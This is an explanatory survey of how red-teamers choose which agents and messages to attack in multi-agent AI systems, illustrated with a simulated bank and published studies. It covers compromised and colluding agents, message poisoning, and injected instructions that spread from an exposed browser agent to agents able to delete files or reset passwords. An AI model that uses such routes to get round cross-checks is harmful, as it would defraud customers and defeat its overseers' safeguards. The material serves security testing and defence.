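# Choosing which agents and messages to attack when testing multi-agent AI systems

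## What a target is in a multi-agent system

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by exchanging messages, each with its own role, tools and instructions. Developers build these systems to split long jobs into parts and to let some agents check the work of others. Red-teamers test a system by attacking it, trying to make the whole group do something harmful that it should refuse to do. The targets are the agents and messages they choose to attack. They can attack any agent, set of agents or message between agents, but they cannot try everything even in a fairly small system, so their choice of targets partly determines which weaknesses they find.

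### Agents, tools and orchestrators

Each agent is built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Software around the model turns its text into actions through tools, which are functions such as looking up a transaction, running a program or sending an email. The tools limit what an agent can do directly. An agent that can only read login records cannot reset a password, whatever text its model produces, but it can send text that leads another agent to reset one.

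Two agents form a multi-agent system once each can affect what the other does or knows, even if both run on the same model. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, delegates the parts and makes or passes on the final decision.

Multi-agent systems were still uncommon in ordinary business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that they had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding products, in which one agent starts several workers and gives them parts of the job. Research groups have built larger systems, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with teams of 45 and 80 agents. Much of the evidence about attacks therefore comes from simulations.

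### A bank with fifteen agents

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MASTRIKE*, simulated the customer-service desk of a retail bank. Customers ask it to freeze a card, stop a payment, reset a password or change an address. A main orchestrator hands each request to group coordinators, which are orchestrators on a smaller scale, and these delegate to specialists:

```
Main orchestrator
├── Verification coordinator
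│   ├── Identity: birth date, phone, address, social security digits
│   ├── Transactions: recent payments, suspicious charges
│   └── Activity: logins and earlier password resets
├── Safeguard coordinator
│   ├── Device trust: known device? expected location?
│   ├── Account history: past lockouts and fraud
│   └── Policy: do the rules allow this action?
└── Action coordinator
    ├── Cards: freeze, cancel, replace, reset PIN
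    ├── Payments: stop, cancel, dispute
    ├── Account access: reset password, lock access
    ├── Profile: change email, address, phone
    └── Notification: send alerts and confirmations
```

The design follows separation of duties, a long-standing rule in human organisations that nobody may both start and approve a consequential action. The acting agents can change an account but leave the gathering of evidence to the six checking agents, which can read records but not change accounts. In a routine case, a customer who has misplaced a card asks the bank to freeze it, using a known device in the expected place. The cards agent freezes the card only after the identity details match, the activity agent finds no recent password resets, and the safeguard agents report low risk and a policy that permits the freeze.

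So no single agent decides, but Xu and colleagues also show how this arrangement can fail. In one test, the bank received a request to reset a customer's password to one the attacker had chosen. The request came from an unfamiliar device and an internet address that did not fit the customer's pattern. The testers had compromised the identity agent and the device-trust agent, and both vouched for the request. The activity agent, which the testers had not compromised, still flagged the recovery attempt as risky. The account-access agent reset the password anyway, and the orchestrator recorded a decision to proceed.

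The system ignored that flag even though, on paper, the verification and safeguard branches must each clear a sensitive action. A strict version of the rule would have stopped the action at one objection, but in the run the favourable reports were enough. The checks also depend on one another. The policy agent works partly from the other safeguards' signals, so a false report about a device may mislead it as well. The diagram alone could not show that corrupting two checks would be enough, so finding this out required testing that pair.

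### The system as a graph

Researchers usually represent a multi-agent system as a directed graph, G = (V, E). In *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), each node in V is an agent and each edge in E is a channel, a one-way link over which one agent sends messages to another. A two-way exchange therefore needs two channels. The bank has 14 lines of delegation, so it has 28 channels if every specialist and coordinator reports back to the agent that delegated its task.

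The pattern of channels is the topology. Li and colleagues tested six named ones:

| Topology | Pattern | Agents | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent passes its work to the next | 5 | 4 |
| Ring | a chain that closes on itself | 5 | 5 |
| Hub | one central agent exchanges messages with all the others | 5 | 8 |
| Hierarchy | supervisors delegate to agents below them | 6 | 10 |
| Hybrid | supervision plus some channels between workers | 6 | 14 |
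| Mesh | every agent sends to every other | 5 | 20 |

Five agents can have anywhere from 4 to 20 channels, depending on which agents can send messages to which others. A tester who attacks messages instead of agents therefore has more targets to choose from when the system has more agents or more connections between them.

The graph does not show who has the authority to do what, which matters a good deal for choosing targets. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses four topologies from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). In the decentralised one, all agents are peers and each has a channel to every other. In the hybrid one, an orchestrator exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers all exchange messages with each other. The two sets of channels are identical, but in the hybrid system one agent assigns the subtasks and composes the final answer,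 and counting edges cannot identify that agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, makes the general point that the damage depends on what authority an attacker can reach through an agent, as well as on which agents the attacker can reach.

The topology lists the channels that agents may use, but it doesn't show what happens in a particular run. For example, a request to freeze a card may never involve the profile agent.

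### Bad input, compromised agents and altered messages

A tester can feed the system bad input, take control of an agent, or change a message on its way. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, a benchmark of 1,356 test cases, separate these with a small formula. An agent's message is

m = π(I, P, M, T),

where π is the behaviour of the language model, I the instruction that the agent has received, P its profile (the standing description of its role), M its memory and T its tools. Adversarial input alters I, M or the descriptions of the tools. A malicious agent has an altered profile P. Message poisoning leaves the agent's components alone and replaces m after the agent has produced it.

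In the bank, bad input might be a request with false recovery evidence, or misleading text in a record that an agent will read. All fifteen agents then work as designed, and the test measures whether the checks catch the bad input.

A compromised agent is one whose outputs the tester controls or manipulates. If the tester controls the device-trust agent, that agent can report that an unknown device is trusted, repeat the claim when the coordinator asks again, and misuse its tools.

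A message perturbation changes a message between two agents but leaves the agents themselves unchanged. For example, the identity agent correctly reports a mismatch, but the coordinator receives a report of a match. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated returns desk, where rewriting a database agent's message changed the system's decision from deny to approve. They altered content at only one channel, and every later agent ran normally and could ignore the false information, pass it on or make it worse. They used the rewriting as a measurement technique and did not assume that a real attacker could reach every channel. They therefore distinguish a channel's exposure (how easily a given attacker can reach it) from its criticality (how much harm follows if someone corrupts it).

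The distinction between agent and message goes back at least to *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a separate tool for each. AutoTransform turns an agent faulty, and AutoInject puts errors into an agent's messages. In one of the paper's examples, AutoInject added a mistake to a piece of code, and a second agent noticed it and told the first to correct it. When only the message is altered, the sender can still fix the error after another agent points it out, but it may not do so if the tester controls the sender itself.

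The difference between compromising an agent and perturbing one of its channels depends on the topology. A checking agent in the bank reports to one coordinator, so controlling everything it sends is nearly the same as perturbing a single channel. In a mesh of five agents, each agent has four outgoing channels. Compromising an agent gives the attacker control of all four, while perturbing one channel leaves three honest messages that may contradict the altered one.

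Published labels are also not always consistent. Xu and colleagues allow a tester to compromise an agent by planting instructions in its prompt, manipulating its tools or altering its environment, but An and colleagues would class part of this as adversarial input. Two results about "compromised agents" may therefore come from different interventions. Yang and colleagues say a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, should cover the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as the party and property being protected. They distinguish an outsider who controls content the system reads, a user, a member who controls one or more agents, and someone who controls shared infrastructure such as a message router. They add that position alone reveals little about an attack, since two attackers in the same position may be able to change quite different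 things.

### Coalitions, budgets and success rates

A coalition is a set of agents that the tester compromises together in one test. In the password case, the coalition was the identity and device-trust agents. The compromise budget, written k, is the largest number of agents or channels that the tester may corrupt at once. Xu and colleagues report their main results for k = 2. They also bar the tester from compromising the agent that holds the forbidden tool, which for a password reset is the account-access agent. The coalition has to influence that agent through other agents' messages.

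The value of k is an assumption about the attacker, and researchers disagree about which value is sensible. An and colleagues allow one malicious agent, which they consider the more realistic case. They follow work on Byzantine fault tolerance in distributed computing, which guarantees correct behaviour only while the faulty share of a system stays small. Xu and colleagues designed their malicious tasks to succeed only if several agents fail together. If that design works, a tester who attacked the bank's agents one at a time would find nothing and might conclude that the system was safe.

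Testers summarise the outcome as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test runs in which the system does the harmful thing that the test defines as failure. If 12 of 20 password requests end in a reset, the ASR is 60%. With only 20 requests, each result changes the ASR by five percentage points. The ASR also depends on how the test defines failure. In *MASTRIKE*, an attack succeeds when the system runs the forbidden tool to achieve the malicious goal. *MESA* takes the tasks that the system gets right without interference and counts how many it gets wrong under attack. If an altered message makes a shop refuse a refund that it should have paid, the attack succeeds by the measure in *MESA* but not by the one in *MASTRIKE*, because no forbidden action took place.

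### Why testers have to choose

Xu and colleagues count six attackable agents in the bank, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible coalitions, including the empty one. That is few enough to test exhaustively, and they did. Their simulated software company has 20 agents. If a tester could compromise any of them, there would be 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples.

Those figures must be multiplied by the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues used 80 tasks per domain to measure the effect of coalitions, and running every pair and triple on 80 tasks takes 106,400 runs. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so a careful tester would repeat each run. Running each test five times brings the total to 532,000. The *MESA* study took about 240,000 runs and 8,100 GPU hours, on fairly small models. A team of 80 agents, the size of Anthropic's largest, has 82,160 triples.

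The number of possible combinations grows in the same way for channels. The bank's 28 channels form 378 pairs, and each channel may carry several messages in a run, any of which the tester could alter.

A random sample of targets may not be enough, because attacks can succeed far more often at some points than at others. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a two-agent system for banking tasks, in which a planner writes a plan and an executor carries it out. Malicious instructions were inserted at one of three points. When the planner received the task, the ASR was 87% or 92%, depending on the executor's model. When the executor received the plan, it was 11% in one setting and zero in the other three. After the executor had finished, it was about 96%. The experiment is small, and the published figures for its two malicious goals are identical at two of the three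 points, so the results for the two goals should probably not count as independent confirmations. But the gap is very large, and a tester who had tried only the handover from planner to executor would have concluded that the system was nearly immune.

Before anyone has seen a system fail, the tester must decide where to attack, with little to go on besides the graph, the agents' roles and perhaps some ordinary runs. Xu and colleagues choose by measuring the effect of coalitions on sample tasks and computing Shapley values, which average what each agent adds to a group. After a failure, somebody must decide which agent was responsible. Reid and colleagues call this attribution, which means assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents, and to the people or organisations behind them, whose actions produced it.

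The second question can be hard to answer. In the password case, the testers knew which two agents they had corrupted. An investigator with only the trace, the record of what each agent received, produced and did, would see that the identity agent accepted bad evidence, the device-trust agent approved a strange device, the account-access agent performed the reset, and the orchestrator let the reset stand despite a warning. Any of these agents might have prevented the loss. Reid and colleagues also warn that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm built up from many actions that were each reasonable on their own.

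## Deciding which agents and channels are candidates

Testers cannot rank agents or channels until they have decided what counts as a failure and which parts of the system the attacker can change. He and colleagues put both decisions into one formula. The attacker looks for the change S that gives

max Evaluator(system, Q, G), with S in Θ,

where Q is the request that starts the run, G is the malicious goal and Θ is the set of changes open to the attacker. S might be an altered agent profile, tool or message. The evaluator is the rule for scoring whether a run reached the goal. Two testers who search for S in the same way can still end up with different targets if they disagree about the evaluator or about Θ.

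### What counts as failure

Xu and colleagues check whether an agent used the forbidden tool, which they call the target tool. An automated judge inspects the simulated records to see whether the malicious action took place. If every agent in the bank approves a fraudulent reset but none runs the reset tool, the attack has failed.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it turns a correct answer wrong, so their results depend partly on how accurate the system was before the attack. Their returns desk had 20 tasks, and a hierarchy of agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got only 40% of them right without an attack. That system's attack success rate is therefore based on only eight tasks, and one more successful attack raises it by 12.5 percentage points.

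Testers can also count how many agents adopt the attacker's view. In opinion studies, the attack succeeds when a majority of agents does so, even if none of them acts on it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which manipulated knowledge spread between agents and produced a false consensus.

The bank's identity agent could rank quite differently under these definitions. Suppose the tester compromises that agent alone:

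- If failure means a forbidden password reset, the agent probably ranks low. It can vouch for an impostor, but Xu and colleagues designed their malicious tasks so that several checks have to fail together.
- If failure means a wrong answer, it may rank near the top. One false report of a mismatch could be enough to make the bank turn away a genuine customer.
- If failure means that most of the fifteen agents believe a false claim about the customer, the main orchestrator looks like the better target. It sends messages to all three coordinators, while the identity agent reports to only one.

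These rankings follow from the bank's design, and nobody has measured them, but some experimental evidence suggests that the goal matters. Xu and colleagues found that the agent that retrieves transactions was critical in payment tasks and unimportant in others, even with the same general definition of failure. In the planner-executor experiment by He and colleagues, the few attacks that succeeded at the handover all aimed to leak private data rather than cause a harmful action. That difference is small, and it appeared with only one of the two executor models.

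He and colleagues list four malicious goals: causing harmful behaviour, exhausting resources, degrading performance and leaking private data. A tester interested in leaks would include the bank's notification agent because it sends messages to customers, even though it has no influence on whether a reset goes ahead.

### What the attacker knows

He and colleagues also sort attackers by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker knows no more than an ordinary user, and a white-box attacker knows everything. A grey-box attacker knows or can infer part of it, such as the likely division of roles or the model behind one agent.

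Xu and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the roles and topology and can read the messages between agents, but cannot access the models' parameters. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the topology, the roles and the kinds of task, but cannot read an agent's memory or intermediate reasoning, edit its standing instructions or add channels. They let the attacker know the topology so that the system's security does not depend on keeping it secret.

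Keeping the topology secret seems to be weak protection. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who began with no knowledge of the topology but could send requests through the public interface, read the final answers, and alter web pages or documents that the agents might open. From the answers alone, the testers reconstructed the agents and channels with an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means finding every agent and channel and inventing none.

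With GPT-4o as the underlying model, attacks that used the reconstructed map made the systems carry out harmful instructions in 40–54% of runs, depending on the framework and topology. When Liang and colleagues withheld the map and spread the malicious content without guidance, the rate fell to 2–8%. A tester who assumes an outsider can never learn the topology may therefore greatly underestimate what that outsider can do.

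### Exposure and criticality

An attacker may know that a channel exists without being able to reach it. In Li and colleagues' terms, a channel's exposure can vary between attackers, while its criticality, the harm done if someone corrupts it, stays the same.

They sorted the channels of their returns desk into four exposure tiers, according to the role of the sending agent:

| Tier | Sending agent | What the attacker needs |
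|---|---|---|
| Direct | Customer-facing agent | Ordinary user input, which shapes the message |
| Tool-low | Database agent | Write access to records that users control |
| Tool-high | Policy agent | Write access to curated reference material |
| Internal | Supervisor, manager or transaction agent | Control of an internal agent, or a way to intercept its messages |

Internal channels were often the most damaging, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 70% in the ring. Direct and tool-low channels reached between 5% and 18%. Tool-low channels did more harm than direct ones because later agents treated database reports as facts but were more sceptical of the customer's claims. A tester who tries only false claims from the customer could miss the greater harm done through tool-low channels.

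These figures describe what happens once false content is already on the channel. To compare risks, a tester also needs the chance that the attacker gets it there:

chance of harm = chance of reaching the channel × ASR once there.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching an internal channel where the attack success rate (ASR) is 70%, and a 50% chance of reaching a database channel where the ASR is 15%. The chance of harm is 3.5% through the internal channel and 7.5% through the database. The chances of reaching each channel are illustrative and hard to estimate in practice.

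Li and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacker could use only one reachable channel per task. The baseline attack success rate was 16.3% in the hub and about 4% in the ring. Attacks on the ring's internal channels are very damaging, but the ring was one of the safer layouts against an attacker who could not reach them. An insider or a break-in could still expose those channels, but a tester concerned about attacks from outside customers would do better to start with the hub.

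### The easiest agent to fool

The difference between exposure and criticality helps explain a result from Liang and colleagues. They tried two existing attacks, one of which uses deceptive pop-up windows, on single agents that operate a computer. The ASR ranged from 36.7% to 76.7%, depending on the attack and the model. They then tried the same attacks on three multi-agent systems, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. Neither attack made any of these systems carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file.

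The comparison uses two definitions of failure. A single agent failed if it clicked on a malicious pop-up or produced an incorrect output, whereas a multi-agent system failed only if it did something harmful. Some of the fall from 76.7% to zero may therefore come from the stricter definition, and the result does not show that adding agents makes a system safe.

In the LangManus case, the pop-up got a harmful instruction into the browser agent, but the instruction went no further. The browser agent was exposed and easy to fool but could not delete files. The file-manager agent, which could, had no direct contact with the outside world.

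Liang and colleagues then designed an attack around the topology. In their LangManus example, a malicious instruction passed from the browser agent to the supervisor, then to the planner and finally to the file manager, which deleted the file. They tested this kind of attack in 180 configurations, with 50 runs each. They counted the entry agent as failing if it passed the attacker's instruction to the next agent, and the whole system as failing if it carried the instruction out. Attack success rates were 56% to 94% for entry agents and 40% to 78% for whole systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

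A tester should therefore note where an attacker can enter and, separately, which agents have the authority to do damage. Testing only whether the browser agent could be fooled would have given a high score without showing any harm to the system. The browser agent still belonged in the test, even though it cannot delete files, because the attack began there.

Some exposed inputs are poor targets. Liang and colleagues also attacked two popular applications, a research assistant with 8 agents and a trading system with 12, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. In two of the three failures, the corrupted content was saved to files that no agent read again during the run. In the third, the exposed input was mostly numerical market data, which left little room for misleading text. Li and colleagues similarly exclude channels from their ranking if no agent uses the message before the system reaches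 its outcome.

### What testers leave out

Even a reachable and powerful agent can make a poor target. A tester who controlled the bank's account-access agent could have it reset the password, but would learn nothing about the other agents' checks. Xu and colleagues put the agent with the target tool off limits, so the attack has to work through an honest agent.

In one test on a simulated sales system, the malicious request was for a refund of $192,000, although the client's recorded payments came to only $153,600. The testers compromised the agent that reviews past payments and the agent that applies the refund limits, and both cleared the request. An honest payment agent then issued the refund. The test showed a weakness in how the payment agent relied on the others, which the testers would have missed if they had controlled the payment agent directly.

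The exclusion also limits what the results can show. Xu and colleagues count six attackable agents in the bank, the same as the number of checking agents. If the checking agents are those six, the ranking also leaves out the main orchestrator and all three coordinators. An agent missing from the ranking has no score, so its absence is not evidence that it is safe.

A list of agents and channels may also omit shared memory. He et al. leave it out of their analysis because its design varies so much between systems. Li et al. rank only the channels between agents, but note that tool outputs and memory retrieval also carry security-relevant information. If several agents read the same memory store, it may belong on the list even though it is neither an agent nor a channel.

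### Official guidance

Security engineers call this preparation threat modelling. Government agencies now recommend it for AI agents, although their advice is mostly for organisations that deploy agents.

The broadest official document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), whose partners include the American cyber agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber centres (CISA, 2026). The guidance groups risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Its recommendations include threat modelling, isolation and human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The Directorate's website describes tools, external data and memory as parts of one interconnected attack surface, which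 supports listing them as candidates alongside agents and messages.

Singapore's equivalent is the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May 2026 version added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. The framework describes each agent by its "action-space", meaning the systems the agent can access and whether it can change them or only read them. A tester can work this out from the permissions alone and roughly estimate how critical each agent is before running any attacks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the framework also recommends threat modelling to find risks such as memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise.

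OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guides, offers more specialised advice. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies an existing catalogue of agent threats to multi-agent systems. NIST, the American standards agency, has a project to adapt its standard security controls to AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but it still listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case in October 2026.

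### The bank under two attackers

Suppose failure means the bank resets a customer's password to one the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues' rule removes the account-access agent, which leaves fourteen agents.

The first attacker is an outsider who poses as the customer. In *When AI agents interact*, Australia's National AI Centre advises organisations to assume that an agent might be attacked if it connects to anonymous people. That advice applies here because the bank does not know who is asking until the identity check is complete. The second attacker is an employee who maintains the safeguard branch and can edit the instructions of its coordinator and three specialists.

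| Agent | Outsider | Safeguard employee |
|---|---|---|
| Main orchestrator | Yes, it reads the request | No |
| Identity | Yes, it checks details the outsider supplies | No |
| Device trust | Yes, it examines the outsider's device and location | Yes |
| Account history | Reachable, but unlikely to help | Yes |
| Activity | Reachable, but unlikely to help | No |
| Policy | Only through other agents | Yes |
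| Safeguard coordinator | Only through other agents | Yes |
| Account access | Excluded | Excluded |
| The other seven agents | No | No |

The outsider has useful ways in through the main orchestrator, the identity agent and the device-trust agent. Failed logins would also leave traces for the activity and account-history agents, but those traces should make a reset look more suspicious. If the tester works with channels, the candidates are the main orchestrator's three outgoing channels and the reports from the identity and device-trust agents, or 5 of the bank's 28 channels. Li and colleagues would class a supervisor's channels as internal, but copying their tiers by job title would miss that this bank's most senior agent reads the outsider's words directly, because the bank has no separate customer-facing agent.

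The employee has four candidate agents and seven outgoing channels. With a compromise budget of k = 2, there are 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs to test. An administrator who could edit any agent except the excluded one would have 14 candidates and 91 pairs.

The employee's six pairs don't include identity and device trust, the pair in the earlier password case, because those two agents belong to different branches. The outsider can give both agents false evidence, but controls an agent only if that evidence also lets the outsider take it over. The administrator could compromise both agents, and the safeguard employee could too with help from someone who maintains the verification branch.

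The list changes again if failure means turning away a genuine customer. The activity and account-history agents then become useful to the outsider, because repeated failed logins in the customer's name could lead honest agents to refuse a legitimate request.

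## Choosing agents by role and position in the network

Once testers have a list of candidates, the easiest way to choose among them is to guess from the job descriptions and the communication graph. Both exist before anyone attacks the system, so this requires no test runs. Testers seem to have chosen targets this way in most published tests. Xu and colleagues, who instead measure agents' effects, say that earlier testers relied on role descriptions, topology or intuition.

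### Reading the bank's diagram

Choosing by role means picking the agent whose job seems to matter most for the failure being tested. For a fraudulent password reset, a tester would probably consider the identity agent first, because its job is to catch impostors. A tester choosing by intuition picks whatever looks weak, perhaps based on experience with similar systems.

Choosing by position uses only the graph. A hub exchanges messages with many other agents, while a leaf exchanges them with only one. The simplest measure is an agent's degree, the number of agents it has direct contact with. Another is betweenness, which in a tree like the bank's is the number of pairs of other agents whose messages must pass through this one. If every agent reports back to the one above it, the bank's agents score as follows:

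| Agent | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Main orchestrator | 3 | 64 |
| Action coordinator | 6 | 55 |
| Verification coordinator | 4 | 36 |
| Safeguard coordinator | 4 | 36 |
| Each of the eleven specialists | 1 | 0 |

The two measures rank different agents first. The action coordinator has the highest degree only because it has five specialists below it, while the other coordinators have three. Neither measure distinguishes between the specialists, which include all six checking agents, so a tester can't use the graph to choose which check to corrupt.

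### How published tests picked their agents

The tests of AutoTransform in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* made one agent faulty at a time in six existing systems. The choice followed the agents' jobs:

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
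| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

In every system, the faulty agent was one that produces the work, and the agent that makes the final decision was left intact. This is a sensible way to test whether other agents catch a mistake, but it affects the paper's main finding, which is that performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper's explanation is that a hierarchy has a higher-level agent, such as the judge in MAD, that sees several versions of the answer. A faulty judge would have removed that protection, and the hierarchy might then have looked like the weakest structure. In some settings, injecting errors into a debater's messages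 even improved MAD's score, by up to 12.1%.

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built a benchmark around five systems of four agents each, for news, education, finance, healthcare and law. They designed the agents by hand. The legal system, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the inner workings of the models. Three of the six attack types involve compromised agents:

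- one agent gives false or useless output (a "Byzantine" agent);
- two agents collude on a harmful goal;
- two agents with similar functions contradict each other.

The definition of the contradiction attack therefore includes a rule about roles, while the other two leave the choice of agents open.

The attacks using one agent and two had different criteria for success, so their success rates don show whether one target is better than two. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, a single Byzantine agent succeeded in 48% of 50 cases and a colluding pair in 6%. The Byzantine agent needed only to mislead the others or make the task fail, while the pair succeeded only if both agents ran their harmful tools. At least one of the pair did so in 48% of cases.

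In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what they call group collusive attacks (GCA). By default, two of five agents are attackers. The attackers back each other's claims, try to discredit one honest agent, or reject whatever outsiders propose. For general-knowledge questions, the five roles are coordinator, expert, summariser, evaluator and decision maker. The decision maker gives the final answer, so a pair that includes it has a much easier task than a pair that has to persuade it. Tao and colleagues report average success rates by attack, model, dataset and topology, so their results do not show which pair of roles did the most damage.

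Xu and colleagues adapted TAMAS, GCA and AutoTransform to their own systems, and the attacks rarely succeeded. However, these attacks differed from the team's method in several ways, not only in their choice of targets.

### A model of how beliefs spread

Someone who targets the hub needs a reason to expect that it matters. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, take one from sociology. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990, describes how members of a group change their opinions when they listen to each other but remain partly attached to their original views. For agent i, the belief after the next round of messages is

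bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

This is a weighted average of the agent's starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' current beliefs.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bᵢ(t) | Agent i's belief after round t |
| sᵢ | Its starting belief, before it hears from anyone |
| γᵢ | Stubbornness: the weight, from 0 to 1, that it keeps on its starting belief |
| αᵢ | Resistance to peers: how much of the remaining weight it gives to its own current belief |
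| wᵢⱼ | The share of its attention to neighbours that goes to agent j; these shares add up to 1 |
| Σⱼ | The sum over all of agent i's neighbours |

An agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Tracking only the probability that each agent gives to the attacker's answer is enough to follow the attack. The attacker has γ = 1, so its belief never changes.

An attacker's position affects the final result only when honest agents keep some attachment to their starting beliefs (γ > 0). Each honest agent then settles at a compromise that depends partly on where the attacker is. With no attachment (γ = 0), a single attacker that never changes its belief eventually convinces every agent in a connected network from any position, although a hub attacker does so sooner than a leaf attacker.

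### Six agents and one attacker

In an example group of six agents, the attacker always holds belief 1 and the five honest agents start at belief 0. Each honest agent gives a weight of 0.2 to its starting belief and 0.8 to the average of its neighbours' beliefs. These weights correspond to γ = 0.2, α = 0 and equal attention shares in the model.

When the attacker is the hub of a star network, each honest agent is a leaf and receives messages only from the attacker, so its belief becomes 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

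**Attacker in a fully connected group.** Each honest agent hears the attacker and four other honest agents. All five are in the same situation, so they settle at the same belief x:

x = 0.8 × (1 + 4x)/5 = 0.16 + 0.64x,

which gives x = 0.16/0.36 = 0.44.

**Attacker at a leaf of a star.** The honest hub, with belief h, hears the attacker and four honest leaves with belief l. The leaves hear only the hub, so

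h = 0.8 × (1 + 4l)/5 and l = 0.8h.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h = 0.16 + 0.512h, so the hub settles at 0.33 and the other leaves at 0.26.

The agents approach these values at different speeds:

| Attacker's position | Honest agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Leaves | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fully connected | All five | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
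| Leaf | Hub | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Leaf | Other leaves | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

A short test would therefore underestimate a leaf attacker. After three rounds, the other leaves' beliefs have moved only half as far as they eventually will. Tao and colleagues allow at most three rounds, while Abedini and colleagues run ten. After ten rounds, all the beliefs in this example are within about 0.01 of their final values.

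The gap between positions widens as the group grows. With 21 agents and the same weights, a hub attacker still moves every leaf to 0.80. An attacker in a fully connected group moves the others to only 0.17, and a leaf attacker moves the hub to 0.10 and the other leaves to 0.08. Extra honest agents dilute the attacker's influence unless the others receive messages only from the attacker.

These results depend on the assumption of equal attention. A confident or persuasive attacker may get more than an equal share, which the graph would not show. If the hub in the six-agent star gives half its attention to a leaf attacker, the hub settles at 0.59 and the other leaves at 0.47. That leaf attacker has more influence than an attacker in the fully connected group who gets an equal share. Abedini and colleagues prove that a hub attacker always does best and a leaf attacker worst, but the proof compares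 attackers who receive the same share of attention.

### What the experiments found

Abedini and colleagues tested the prediction on groups of six agents, one of them malicious. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool for a request. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages with its neighbours for ten rounds and reported its probabilities after each round. The malicious agent had instructions to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers also tried four settings for how stubborn and persuasive the honest agents were.

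They placed the attacker at the hub of a star network, at a random leaf of the star, or at a random position in a fully connected group. They kept only the questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

| Attacker's position | Average belief of honest agents in the worked example | Measured ASR |
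|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Leaf | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The order is the same in both columns and held across all six model families, but the columns measure different things. With only two possible answers, an agent with belief 0.44 would still choose the right one, so the fully connected group in the worked example would have an ASR of zero. The real agents had more than two answers to choose from and did not all start from the same belief.

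Abedini and colleagues also fitted the equation to the recorded conversations. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs, depending on the model and the dataset. When they fitted it to the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. This is good evidence that the equation describes such discussions well, although the last three rounds may be fairly easy to predict, since beliefs have often settled by then. The equation is less useful for choosing a target in advance, because the researchers estimated stubbornness and attention from completed conversations.

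The choice of language model mattered at least as much as position. In one setting with no defence, the attack success rate averaged over the three positions was 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, and 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Is a star weaker than a fully connected group?

Abedini and colleagues conclude that star-shaped systems have a smaller safety margin than fully connected ones. That is true if the attacker can take the hub, but a star has only one hub. If the attacker is equally likely to control any of the six agents, the average ASR in the star is

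(0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6 = 0.31,

slightly below the 0.33 in the fully connected group. In the worked example the same calculation gives 0.36 for the star and 0.44 for the fully connected group. So a star is more dangerous when the hub is exposed and probably no worse when the attacker lands somewhere at random.

This may explain why Tao and colleagues found the highest ASR in a fully connected group. With DeepSeek-V3.1, their three attacks averaged an ASR of 56% there and between 44% and 46% in the star and two other topologies. These figures are hard to rely on, however, because elsewhere the paper gives an average of only 44% for the same model and attacks in a fully connected group, which would remove the difference.

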